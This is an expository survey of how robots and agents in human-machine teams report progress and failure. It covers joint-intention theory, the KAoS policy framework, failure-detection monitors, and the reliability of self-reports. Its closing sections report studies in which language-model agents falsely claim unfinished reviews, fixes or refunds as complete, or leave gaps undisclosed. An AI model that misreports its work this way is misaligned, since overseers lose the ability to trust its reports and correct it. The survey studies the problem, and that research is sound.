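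The notification rules are harder to derive. Suppose G hears a hissing noise and leaves its search pattern to investigate without being asked. The team has not achieved its goal, which is still possible and relevant. Nobody else has agreed to the detour, so G and the team leader have no joint persistent goal about it. None of the theory's conditions for ending a goal requires G to announce that it has started investigating.

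Levesque and colleagues do predict some messages at the start of an action, when agents have what they call a joint intention. This is a joint persistent goal to perform an action while mutually believing, throughout, that the parties are performing it. They expect such agents to say something like "Ready" at the beginning and an occasional "uh-huh" afterwards to maintain that belief. But these signals concern an action the parties have agreed to do together. G would therefore have this reason to report its detour only if the detour interrupted the search, because the leader's belief that G was searching would then be false.

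A better reason for the start report is that a leader must be able to predict and direct the team, as in any joint activity. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) suggests policies that require a signal before certain actions. A leader who hears about the detour can send U downstairs or call G back. Unlike the derivation, this argument depends on circumstances. It is strong if the leader's plan relies on G and weak if G will be back in five seconds.

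The other two notification rules have mostly the same basis. When a higher authority asks an idle robot to do something, no joint goal between the robot and its leader has ended. When a robot finishes something it started alone, the leader was never a party to it. If the leader answered the start notice with "good, find out what it is", the leader would become a party, and G would then owe a report on the noise for the same reason it owes one on the cylinder.

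The theory also does not cover every kind of goal. In *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance*, Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues (2007) criticize models of teamwork for dealing almost entirely with goals to achieve something and ignoring goals to keep something true. A joint persistent goal starts from the mutual belief that p is still false, so two robots guarding an exit that is already secure do not fit the definition without some rewording. Yet their leader would want to know if the exit stopped being secure.

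### Helping a partner to succeed

*On Acting Together* requires anyone in a joint commitment to report. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, call this requirement "strong and rigid" and derive communication from looser conditions. Their SharedPlans theory has no separate joint intention. A group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in at least part of a recipe for the job, have plans for its parts, and have suitable intentions towards the whole job and each other's work.

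Some of these intentions concern other people's actions. In the main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and Dan the lasagna. Kate can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, but she can intend that he be able to make it. An intention-to commits an agent to working out how to do something and eventually doing it. An intention-that commits the agent to avoiding conflicts, such as taking the only pan Dan can use, and to considering actions that might help.

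A robot that must consider what would help its team may decide to report. Suppose G gets wedged under a shelf on the ground floor. U may still find the cylinder, so the joint persistent goal in the warehouse example remains achievable and does not create a duty to report. It would create one if the team had defined its goal as each robot searching its own floor, so the duty depends heavily on the wording of p. In a SharedPlan, G still intends that the whole search get done, and it knows that its part won't be. It must therefore consider anything that would help, and telling U is an obvious option.

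SharedPlans also offers some support for the rule about higher authorities. Grosz and Kraus say that an agent that notices a resource conflict will consider acting to prevent it, typically by informing the affected partner. A robot is a resource in its leader's plan, so if the commander sends G elsewhere and G knows that the lieutenant is counting on it, the same reasoning gives G a motive to tell the lieutenant.

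An obligation to consider reporting is weaker than an obligation to report, though. An agent may decide that telling its partners would take too many resources, and an agent that drops out altogether will explain itself only if its other intentions give it a reason to. "Some people communicate in such situations; others do not," write Grosz and Kraus, who think designers can build either sort of agent. This flexibility could save a lot of radio traffic, but it has a serious drawback for a leader, because the robot most likely to have dropped the plan is also the one least obliged to report it.

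### Commitments without mutual belief

Singh (1998), in *The Intentions of Teams*, objects to building teamwork on mutual belief because agents cannot create it over links that may lose or indefinitely delay messages. Singh instead uses social commitments, each of which has a debtor, a creditor, a context (usually the team) and a condition that discharges it. In a football team, a corner kick for the opposition commits each player to run back and defend, and releases them from any earlier commitment to advance. The players have this commitment even if they have not formed an endless series of beliefs about one another.

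A robot's reporting duty would fit this format, with the robot as debtor and the team leader as creditor. Notifying the leader discharges the commitment. Singh's operations on commitments also have counterparts in the robot rules. A creditor can release a debtor, which resembles a waiver, and the creditor's role can pass to another agent, as it would when someone else takes over as leader.

This approach doesn't derive a duty to report. Singh says that agents carry out most operations on commitments by speaking to each other, but a debtor discharges a commitment by meeting its condition, and the definition doesn't require the creditor to hear about it. G could commit to searching the ground floor, search it, and be free of the commitment while the leader was still waiting for news. To get a report, the team would have to add a commitment to report, or a social policy that creates one whenever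 a robot accepts a task. Either addition would be much closer to writing a new rule than to deriving the duty from the original commitment.

### Imposing the duty on a robot

Bradshaw and colleagues turn Cohen and Levesque's result into a rule that all team members must receive notice once it becomes known that a joint goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. In their account, agents can bind themselves to a policy voluntarily or an authority can impose one. An imposed duty doesn't require the robot to have a goal, hold a belief about its partner or understand why the report matters.

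The theory can still be useful for simple robots. Smith and Cohen intend their formulas as a specification of how a team should behave, and do not expect agents to reason with them. Grosz and Kraus describe how the computer scientist Nick Jennings adapted the theory of joint intentions into production rules for agents that managed the transport of electricity, and Milind Tambe's STEAM system also builds on it. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, could not see what the definitions and theorems added to the everyday understanding of joint action. The criticism is fair for the convoy, where most people would agree that the drivers should signal. The formal version is more useful for separating cases that intuition treats as the same, such as G being stuck and the search being hopeless.

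An agent that understands its commitment can report events that no one foresaw, such as finding the collection note. Suppose the leader has asked G to search the ground floor, and G follows only the 2008 rules. When G reads the note, it has not completed, aborted or failed its search, so it has nothing to report. It may search for another hour while U does the same upstairs, and then truthfully report that it has completed the search. An agent that knows what the search is for can tell everyone about the note immediately. But it has to connect the note with the team's goal and recognise that U doesn't know about it. If it misses the connection, it won't report the note or realise that it should have.

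A robot needs fewer capabilities to follow a reporting rule than to hold a joint commitment. A robot that can detect only whether its last command succeeded can still comply, and so can a team of robots from several manufacturers whose internal designs have nothing in common. Bradshaw and colleagues add that a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself from a policy enforced from outside. The rule also applies when a lieutenant doubts that a robot shares the team's goal, which is probably when the lieutenant most wants reports. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, that doubt means the two have no joint commitment, so the duty that depends on it disappears.

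The broad rule that Bradshaw and colleagues took from the theory still depends on someone or something recognising that a joint goal has become unachievable or irrelevant. A policy can require G to report that discovery, but it cannot make G understand the collection note. The 2008 rules mostly avoid this difficulty by using events that a robot's software already records, such as the start or end of an action. A simple robot can therefore follow them, but they do not cover a discovery that changes the reason for an action while it is still under way.

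## How a written rule makes a robot send a message

A robot's software can record that an action has ended without notifying anyone. In KAoS, the framework that the Florida researchers used for their 2008 rules, separate software compares recorded events with the rules and informs the robot of what it has to do. If a robot on the pier gets stuck between two pallets while investigating a noise on its own initiative, a rule requires it to notify its team leader that the action has finished. To apply the rule, KAoS needs a definition of "finished", a way to recognise that getting stuck counts, and the name of the current leader.

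### Writing the rule

The definitions come from an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that lists kinds of things and the relations between them. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a core vocabulary of more than 100 classes and properties, covering things such as actors, actions, places, roles and teams. Developers add the terms their application needs, such as the movements a particular robot can make. According to *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, the vocabulary needs to include only the actions that a rule might apply to.

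In this ontology, Finished is a class, and Completed, Aborted and Failed are its subclasses. When the stuck robot's software records the status Failed, KAoS treats it as a case of Finished, so the rule applies. Without Finished, the rule writer would need three versions of each duty, and might not notice a missing one until a robot aborted an action and sent no message. A rule can also name a single subclass. The waiver for remote control, for example, covers only Completed, so a failure still triggers a report. If a developer later adds a status such as "timed out" under Finished, the existing rules will cover it. They won't cover a suspended action unless someone places suspension under Finished too.

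An administrator composes the rule in a program called KPAT. It displays a generic sentence with blanks for the actor, the type of constraint, the action and any further conditions. Clicking on a blank opens a menu of terms from the ontology, which KPAT narrows to those that fit the choices so far. An obligation also needs a trigger, the event that brings the duty into force. In simplified form, the rule for the stuck robot would look something like this:

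```
Robot is obligated to start performing Notify
    which has recipient: the Team Leader of that Robot
after that Robot finishes performing Action
    which has origin: self-initiated
```

KPAT stores the rule in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing classes and their relations. Other software can then infer, for example, that a rule about robots also applies to a Pioneer.

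Ordinary OWL cannot fully express the phrase "of that Robot", because it can require the recipient to be a team leader but not to lead the team of the robot whose action finished. With only the first requirement, the robot could satisfy the rule by notifying the leader of some other team. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services*, met the same limit when they wanted a rule that sends the results of a calculation only to whoever supplied the data. They added role-value maps, which follow two chains of relations and compare where they end. Here one chain would run from the action to the robot that performed it, then to its team and that team's leader, and the other would run from the message to its recipient.

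### When two rules conflict

KAoS compares each new rule with the existing ones before it takes effect. Two rules conflict if they cover overlapping actors, actions and circumstances, make opposite demands and have the same rank. In that case, KAoS rejects the new rule and recommends ways to resolve the conflict. If one rule ranks higher, KAoS accepts both and follows the higher one wherever they overlap.

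The waivers in the acknowledgement set rely on priorities. If an operator steering a robot tells it to turn left, both the duty to acknowledge and the waiver cover the command. The researchers gave the waiver a higher priority, so the robot doesn't have to acknowledge the command.

Priorities can also settle a conflict in a way that nobody intended. Suppose the robot is stuck on part of the pier and the commander orders radio silence there. The notification rule now requires a message that the order forbids. If the two rules have equal rank, and the ontology defines a radioed notice as a kind of transmission, KAoS will flag the conflict when the commander gives the order. If radio silence ranks higher, KAoS will accept the order without flagging the conflict, and the leader won't be told that the robot is stuck. That may be the right outcome, but the person who set the priorities may never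 have considered a stuck robot.

KAoS originally ranked rules by a number assigned to each. This makes checking fast, but Uszok and colleagues found that people may struggle to choose meaningful numbers and remember how they relate to each other. By 2008 they were adding other ways to rank rules, such as putting newer rules above older ones, or rules for Pioneer robots above rules for robots in general. These principles can conflict, as when a new rule for all robots contradicts an old one for Pioneers, so users can also move a rule up or down the ranking by hand.

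The check finds contradictions but not omissions. Under the 2008 rules, a lieutenant gets no report when a borrowed robot finishes its task for the commander. Because this omission doesn't contradict anything, KAoS doesn't warn anyone about it.

### From the event to the message

Once KAoS has accepted a rule, its directory service, which keeps a register of robots, people, teams, roles and rules, converts the rule from OWL into a table that software can search quickly. It then sends the table to the guards that need it. Each robot has a guard on board, a program that stores rules locally and checks actions against them. The guard doesn't have to do the slow reasoning about classes and conflicts, because that happens before the rules are distributed. In the robot system that Johnson and colleagues describe, a check delays an action by about ten milliseconds, and actions that no rule covers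 pass through with no significant delay.

In the pier example, the navigation software stops and reports an error in the robot's programming language. A thin layer of software, which the robot's developers have to supply, translates between that language and the ontology's terms. The guard receives a description of the robot's self-initiated action, whose status is Failed. It compares the description with its rules and returns a list of duties, the most important first. The system looks up who leads the robot's team at that moment, and the robot sends that person the notice.

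A guard can have a forbidden action blocked, but a required action needs an actor to carry it out. Uszok and colleagues note that any application that handles obligations must be able to interpret them when they arrive. The robot therefore still needs code for sending a notice, even though its program doesn't decide when to send one. KAoS can also extend the guard with a monitor, which looks for unfulfilled obligations and alerts the people responsible, and a redirector, which gives an obligation to another actor.

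The researchers showed a chain of such rules working on real robots in a NASA project. In a simulated Mars excursion, an astronaut asked a robot to take a picture of him. The robot was too far away, and a rule prohibited it from moving because of an earlier task, so the action failed. The failure obliged the robot to notify the astronaut and, if he agreed, to try to delegate the job to another robot with a camera. Another rule made the second robot beep before it set off. The robots' own programs had to supply only the simple behaviours of moving, beeping and taking a picture.

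KAoS can also add a report to a plan in advance. In a fictional rescue exercise that Uszok and colleagues described in 2004, planning software drew up the steps for recovering a pilot from the sea, and KAoS checked them against the rules of a military coalition. One rule required notifying the coalition commander of a successful recovery, so KAoS added that notification as a step. Including a report in the plan lets other people prepare for it. This rule covered only success, so a different rule would have been needed to notify the commander if the helicopter had returned without the pilot.

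### Rules that come with a role or a request

KAoS usually attaches rules to roles, so a new robot has a teammate's duties as soon as it joins a team, whoever built it. More specialised roles can inherit these duties and add their own. The directory links the role of leader to a particular person, so when the Commander on the pier moved the tBot to the Lieutenant's team, the tBot had to send its leader notices to the Lieutenant.

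People can also create a rule by asking for a report during a mission. When somebody says "Let me know when you see the target", a dialogue system translates the words into a logical form and then into terms that KAoS can use. KAoS then creates an obligation that is triggered when the robot's target-detection module identifies the target. Once triggered, the robot sends the message "I see the target".

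This works because the request refers to an event that the robot's software already detects. A person might just as naturally tell a colleague, "Let me know if anything seems odd," but KAoS would need a definition of "odd" before it could use it as a trigger. The original request also doesn't specify how long the duty lasts. A person would probably report only the first sighting, but a robot with a permanent rule might repeat the message each time the target reappeared from behind a buoy. KAoS allows both temporary and permanent rules, so whoever designs the translation has to decide which one the speaker meant.

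### Why keep the rule outside the robot?

A programmer could make a robot report its failures by adding a few lines to its code. For one robot with one operator, this may be the better solution, since it needs no ontology, guard or directory. This is harder in a mixed team, where somebody has to write and maintain those lines for every type of robot and may not have access to the source code.

Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three places to put a simpler rule, that robots must beep before they move. If the rule is in the robot's code, people who don't know the code can't see the rule. If developers instead change the ontology so that "move" means "beep and then move", they redefine an ordinary word to get one behaviour. A separate rule doesn't change what the word means, and anyone who uses the system can read and edit the rule. Van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest splitting the knowledge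 up, so that the rule requires a robot to "warn" before it moves, the ontology lists beeping and flashing lights as warnings, and each robot chooses one it can give. The same would work for notices to a leader, with one robot speaking and another sending text.

An outside rule can also supply what a robot's developer left out. Johnson and colleagues mention an uncrewed aircraft that obeyed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. Its operators knew the taxi speed limit, but the aircraft had no information about it. A separate check on its actions might have stopped the command. Similarly, a team can require a robot to report failures even if its manufacturer never thought of that, as long as the robot's software records them where KAoS can access them.

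Johnson and colleagues accept that such policies are unsuitable for low-level real-time control, such as keeping a robot balanced. Policies can still be used for reports, because a delay of ten milliseconds doesn't matter in a message that a person will read, but this unsuitability limits what they can cover. A legged robot may correct its balance many times a second without sending any of those corrections through a guard. No rule could then make it report a near-fall unless its software turned the near-fall into a separate event.

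The case for outside rules rests on demonstrations and experience with other kinds of software. In 2006, Johnson and colleagues said their next step was to measure the benefits quantitatively. They also warned that people can write policies badly and that too many constraints will keep a capable robot from reaching its full potential.

### A simulated emergency on Mars

The 2008 rules give each duty to an individual robot. In the Mars simulation of five astronauts and two rovers, keeping the crew safe is a collective obligation, because nobody knows beforehand which team members will be needed in an emergency. Further rules turn this obligation into individual duties once Benny's spacesuit fails.

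Van Diggelen and colleagues varied the team in three ways, giving eight possible teams. The team could have a leader from the start or wait for a volunteer. The leader could assign each task to an individual or to the whole group, and could direct every step or let the performers coordinate with each other. The first choice is made by appointing a leader in advance or not, and two optional rules control the other two.

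When a team has no leader, a member takes over by registering with the directory, which accepts a new leader only if no other is available. The first member to register becomes leader, so two members who respond at the same moment don't both end up in charge.

The leader then makes a plan by adding a statement to the ontology that certain actions count as fulfilling the team's duty. For example, when Benny's suit fails at 11:00, bringing him to the habitat and then nursing him counts as ensuring safety. Once KAoS has a record that both actions have been performed, it infers that the team has ensured safety, without checking how Benny is.

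Van Diggelen and colleagues give the sequence of events for the two most different teams, the most centralized one and the one that leaves the most to its members.

| | Most centralised team | Most autonomous team |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears from Brenda about the spacesuit | Herman, the leader | All six other members, one at a time |
| How the leader gives out work | Herman asks one individual at a time | Anne sends the whole plan to the team |
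| Who hears that Benny has reached the habitat | Herman | The whole team |
| Who hears that the surgery is over | Herman | The whole team |
| Who hears that the nursing is over | Herman | No report printed |
| Messages printed | 7 | 11 |

The two teams differ more in messages delivered than in messages sent. Five of the autonomous team's 11 messages go to the whole team. If each of those five reaches six other members, the autonomous team has 36 deliveries, compared with seven in the centralised team. Most recipients could do nothing useful with the team-wide messages. For example, the rover's announcement that Benny has arrived matters mainly to Albert, who has to operate next.

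The centralised team needs few messages because they all go to or from Herman, but this also makes the team dependent on him. Albert cannot begin the surgery until the rover has reported to Herman and Herman has asked him to start. If Herman loses his radio after sending the rover out, Benny may arrive at the habitat with nobody ready to treat him. In the autonomous team, Albert already has the plan and can start as soon as he hears from the rover. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't name a best team, because central control makes it easier to choose the most suitable person and to establish who was responsible, while autonomy can speed up the response.

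The trace shows no final report to Anne, although according to the paper, the person who requested the plan in such a team hears when it is finished. The printed trace may be incomplete. Another possible explanation is that KAoS handles a request to a group by creating a new collective duty, which a capable member takes on by becoming leader. Herman would then be nursing Benny as a leader with his own duty, and the rule about reporting back to a requester might not apply to him.

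It is unclear who leads the team in the trace. After Anne takes charge, the rover, Albert and Herman are each obliged in turn to assume the leader role. The trace shows no step in which Anne gives up the role, although the directory is supposed to allow only one leader at a time. If each of them did become leader, a rule to "notify the team leader" would send the report to a different recipient at each stage of the rescue.

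The simulation shows that one set of rules can produce very different patterns of reporting, but it gives little idea of how people would behave under those rules. The simulated astronauts always carried out their duties, and every step succeeded in both traces. Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions*, made the characters less obedient by connecting KAoS to a simulator of how people work. In their version, Brenda can ignore the rules, refuse a detour around a crater and crash into it. Tests with human participants were still to come, and they would matter for reporting too, because a guard can remind a real astronaut to notify the leader but can't make her do it.

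### Where the mechanism breaks

KAoS can respond only to events it receives. If the robot between the pallets keeps spinning its wheels while its navigation software lists the action as under way, the status never changes to Failed and the robot has no duty to report. The monitor for unfulfilled duties won't help, because no duty exists yet. Guards can take information from other sources, so a separate program could compare GPS positions and register that the robot had not moved for two minutes. But a developer would have to anticipate that case and define it as an event.

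Lateness is difficult for a similar reason. A KAoS rule can take effect after a fixed limit, such as two hours, but Uszok and colleagues left progress appraisal and the handling of uncertain information for future research. This may partly explain why the 2008 progress rules apply only when an action ends. A robot's software can easily record that the robot has stopped, but it has to estimate whether the robot is likely to arrive late.

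A leader may also be absent without the system detecting it. Suppose the Lieutenant's laptop battery dies. The directory still lists him as leader, so the stuck robot sends its notice to him and has done what the rule requires. Van Diggelen and colleagues intended their rules for leaderless teams to cover a leader who is temporarily unavailable, but the directory won't accept a replacement while it lists the old leader as available, so something has to detect that he has gone. They also mention a line of succession as an option but don't develop it.

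A robot can lose contact with the directory. A guard can save its rules and work alone, so a robot beyond radio range still has the rule that it must notify its leader, but it may not have the leader's current name. If the Commander moves the robot to another team while it is out of contact, it could come back into range and report to its former leader. Uszok and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that guards in a mobile network cannot always reach the directory, and they were close to finishing a way for guards to pass updates directly to each other. The pier exercise used a single central directory. Keeping several copies of the directory would make the system less dependent on one machine, but if the network split in two, each half might register its own leader.

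Van Diggelen and colleagues left plan failure and replanning to future work, but they thought KAoS could express a duty to report failed actions in the same way as their other rules. The 2008 rules already included such a duty.

Deciding what to do next is harder, and the Florida researchers had built two components to help. One suggests workarounds, and the other weighs their benefits and drawbacks. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a robot that has to detect motion loses its camera. The software might have it use sonar, give the duty to another robot or suspend the duty. Suspending a duty to report would be risky unless somebody told the leader, who would otherwise keep expecting a message that the robot no longer had to send.

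## Whether a robot can judge its own outcomes correctly

KAoS acts on the status that a robot's software records, and this status may be wrong. Suppose the Lieutenant on the pier sends a robot to look behind a shed. If the robot looks and reports that it has finished, or gets stuck and reports that it has failed, he gets a correct report and spends only the time it takes to read it. If the robot gets stuck but its software misses the failure and still lists the action as under way, the Lieutenant hears nothing and waits. He will probably become suspicious after a few minutes, because the shed is nearby.

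A false alarm is a report of failure when nothing has gone wrong. The Lieutenant sends a second robot or walks over himself unnecessarily. One false alarm does little harm, but after several he may stop reacting to failure reports. A report of success on a task the robot has not done is usually the most harmful error, because it gives him no reason to check. If the robot looks behind the wrong shed and reports that it has finished, he crosses the intended shed off his list and moves the search along, leaving the intruder behind him. The robot has still complied with the 2008 rules, which require no check on the recorded outcome.

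### Signs that work is on course

People often notice trouble before a task has failed. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, give the example of Joe, who is driving from an airport to his hotel. He knows roughly how far away the hotel is and how fast the traffic is moving, so he expects to have passed a bridge marked on his map. When the bridge doesn't appear, he suspects a wrong turn, compares the street signs with the map and corrects his route. The bridge is a landmark that helps Joe judge whether he is on track, and a completed step in a plan or a partial result can serve the same purpose.

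Elapsed time is another indicator, since a task that takes much longer than usual has probably run into difficulty. But what counts as late may depend on other people's work or on how long the result stays useful. A photograph of a battlefield goes out of date sooner than a geological survey, so a robot could keep to its own schedule and still deliver the photograph too late. Fuel, battery charge, tools and obstacles also matter. Joe can plan around roadworks he knows about, but he has to re-estimate his arrival time if a road closes unexpectedly.

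A robot can measure its battery voltage and wheel speed very precisely, but Feltovich and colleagues argue that having this detailed information about its internal state is not the same as knowing whether it is making progress. Machines typically cannot work out how their present state will affect what happens later, and they miss important facts about their surroundings. A battery at 40% may be enough for a trip to the shed but too low for a trip to the end of the pier and back. Turning wheels normally mean that a robot is moving, but not when it is wedged between two pallets. To interpret either reading, the robot needs to know what the task requires and what usually happens during it.

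Feltovich and colleagues presented these abilities as goals for future machines. Their rules do go slightly further than the thirteen described earlier. During a continuous action such as searching, a robot must notify the requestor when the status changes, for example when it finds or loses its target. They left it to future work to have robots report that they are struggling or delayed.

### Monitoring a robot while it works

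A recent monitor measures delay in much the way that Joe does. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, worked with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. They trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to estimate how much of a task remains. In a successful demonstration lasting T seconds, the correct answer after t seconds is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 to 0. During a new attempt, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the expected value, using the average length μ of a successful run:

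```
lag = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)
```

If a task usually takes 40 seconds, 0.25 of it should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.6 remains, the lag is the difference, 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a chosen threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on six simulated tasks and six real ones. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on the real tasks, so it ranked about one pair in five wrongly. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any particular one. Someone has to choose the score above which a run counts as a failure, and a lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

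The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks for two other signs of trouble. One is an internal state far from anything in the network's training data. The other is a plan that keeps changing, so that the network's latest predicted movements disagree with those it predicted a moment ago. The monitor raises an alarm if either measure crosses its threshold. The researchers tested it on two networks and six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each combination. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are genuine. The score was 1.00 for one network on a kitchen task but only 0.63 for the other on a task with cups. This score also covers all thresholds, so it gives no single false-alarm rate.

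Designers often set the alarm threshold from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest score in 19 successful runs as its threshold, and counts a false alarm if a later successful run exceeds it at any moment. If conditions stay the same, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the expected false-alarm rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. The evaluation used 320 failed and 80 successful runs.

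Conditions often change, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used thresholds that nine in ten calibration runs stayed below, but one of the monitors it compared, RND-OE, flagged about 60% of successful runs on real robots. RND-OE reacts to unfamiliar camera images, which don't necessarily indicate failure. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, the same method scored a respectable 0.87 when trained on all the tasks, but 0.66 on new tasks.

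Even a correct alarm may not help the leader. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms by whether the robot can still recover and what finishing the task would take, and treats predicting failure alone as insufficient. If a robot has dropped the only sample into the sea, an accurate alarm comes too late for anyone to retrieve the sample.

### Judging a finished attempt from video

Another approach is to give a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. It used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on successful attempts and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better.

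The models were fairly reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. In another recording, an apple drops from the gripper and never reaches the bowl. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest models, answered that the robot had succeeded and described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. When Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of this model's reasoning, they found that it often identified a doubt and then concluded that the robot had succeeded anyway. Longer reasoning did not help, since its wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. A bias towards success is worse for a leader than the opposite bias, because a false report of success usually does more harm than a false alarm.

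Some models built specifically to detect failures have the opposite fault and label successes as failures. RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures in one collection but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, a false-alarm rate of 93%. Its developers had reported about 81% accuracy, but about 80% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been almost as accurate.

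*Guardian* (2025) reports better figures for another specialised model, which recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones. The reliability of its failure reports depends on how often the robot fails. If a robot succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100, the model would raise about eight false alarms and catch about eight of the ten failures. Roughly half of the failure reports would then be false, and about two failures would pass as successes. If the robot failed half the time, about 90% of the failure reports would be genuine. Guardian was also less accurate on unfamiliar material. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.63 across the collections in *FailBench*, compared with about 0.84 for the figures above.

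A leader therefore needs to know how often a robot fails at a task, and the robot could offer an estimate before it starts. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) includes an online study of 101 people, who saw a description and picture of a task with information about the robot's performance, such as its own estimate of its success rate. Before seeing the attempt, they said whether a failure would surprise them and whether they would spend time improving the robot first. Their answers show how people interpret an estimate, but not whether it is accurate. The Lieutenant could test that only over many tasks, by checking, for example, whether the robot succeeds in about nine out of ten attempts when it puts its chances at 90%.

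### Detecting errors from people's reactions

A person standing next to a robot may notice a mistake that the robot's software has recorded as a success. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a system that uses people's reactions to detect such mistakes. Cameras track the user's facial movements, and a language model classifies what the user says. If the system detects a possible reaction to an error while the robot is moving, or within three seconds afterwards, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user says no, the robot apologises and carries out a pre-programmed recovery. If the user says yes, the system becomes less sensitive to facial movements for a while.

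In a study by Stiber and colleagues, 28 people built a bench with a robot arm and then told it how to pack two boxes. For half of them, the robot relied entirely on spoken error reports. The planned errors included fetching the wrong pipe and putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. A robot could easily record these errors as successes because the arm moves as intended.

The system that used reactions detected errors after an average of 9.0 seconds in the assembly task, compared with 11.2 seconds for the version without reactions. In the packing task, it took 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.7. Both versions detected all the assembly errors that participants said they had noticed. For packing errors, the system that used reactions detected all of those participants had noticed, and the version without reactions detected 92%.

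The perfect score depended heavily on participants also reporting errors aloud. Reactions accounted for only 38.5% of detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, where they were no faster than spoken reports. The study also excluded errors that nobody noticed. Stiber and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. False alarms led to questions, which participants generally liked, though a lieutenant with five robots might like them less. The method also needs a person who can see the robot, so it would not help the robot at the locked garage door.

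### When language models declare unfinished work complete

On the pier, ordinary program code determined whether an action had finished. In a robot controlled by a language model, the same model may both decide that the task is over and write the report. Much of the evidence on how well language models judge and report their own results comes from software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer.

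In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

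When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, more reviews covered every file, but in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, the models still did not disclose the gap. Such omissions would matter in a robot subteam like Alpha on the pier, where a robot leader may pass on reports from the others.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. When users challenged an error, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.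 These figures exclude errors that nobody challenged, which may have caused more trouble.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer service, where an agent might announce a refund that is not recorded in the database. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Because the agents succeeded at most tasks, false successes were only about 6% of all runs, which also included telecoms tasks. In Smyth and colleagues' study, which used long jobs designed to test thoroughness, misleading reports made up about 55% of all runs, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the work.

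### Errors of judgement and misleading reports

A robot may make a false report because it misjudged what happened or because it misrepresents its own records. If its wheels slip and it records five metres after travelling three, reporting five is an error of judgement. If its gripper sensor shows that the gripper was empty throughout but it reports delivering the wrench, the report is misleading.

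Smyth and colleagues' test detects misleading reports by comparing an agent's final response with a record of what it did. For example, the record can show that an agent never opened a file it claims to have read. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model intended to deceive. Misleading reports and errors of judgement need different remedies. Better sensors can reduce errors of judgement, but they won't help if the robot ignores their readings when it reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish, though they did not test this explanation.

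*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a physical robot's situation. Models worked in simulated houses, where each saw only the view from its own position, received no signal that an action had worked, and was supposed to end each task with a report. Across 1,000 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a false report in 24.6% and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in 69.9%. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no measurable progress. The test cannot show whether a model misjudged the situation or simply used "success" as its usual way of ending a task.

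Some models had the opposite problem. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 tasks but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around the house instead. A leader would have kept waiting for a report after the job was done.

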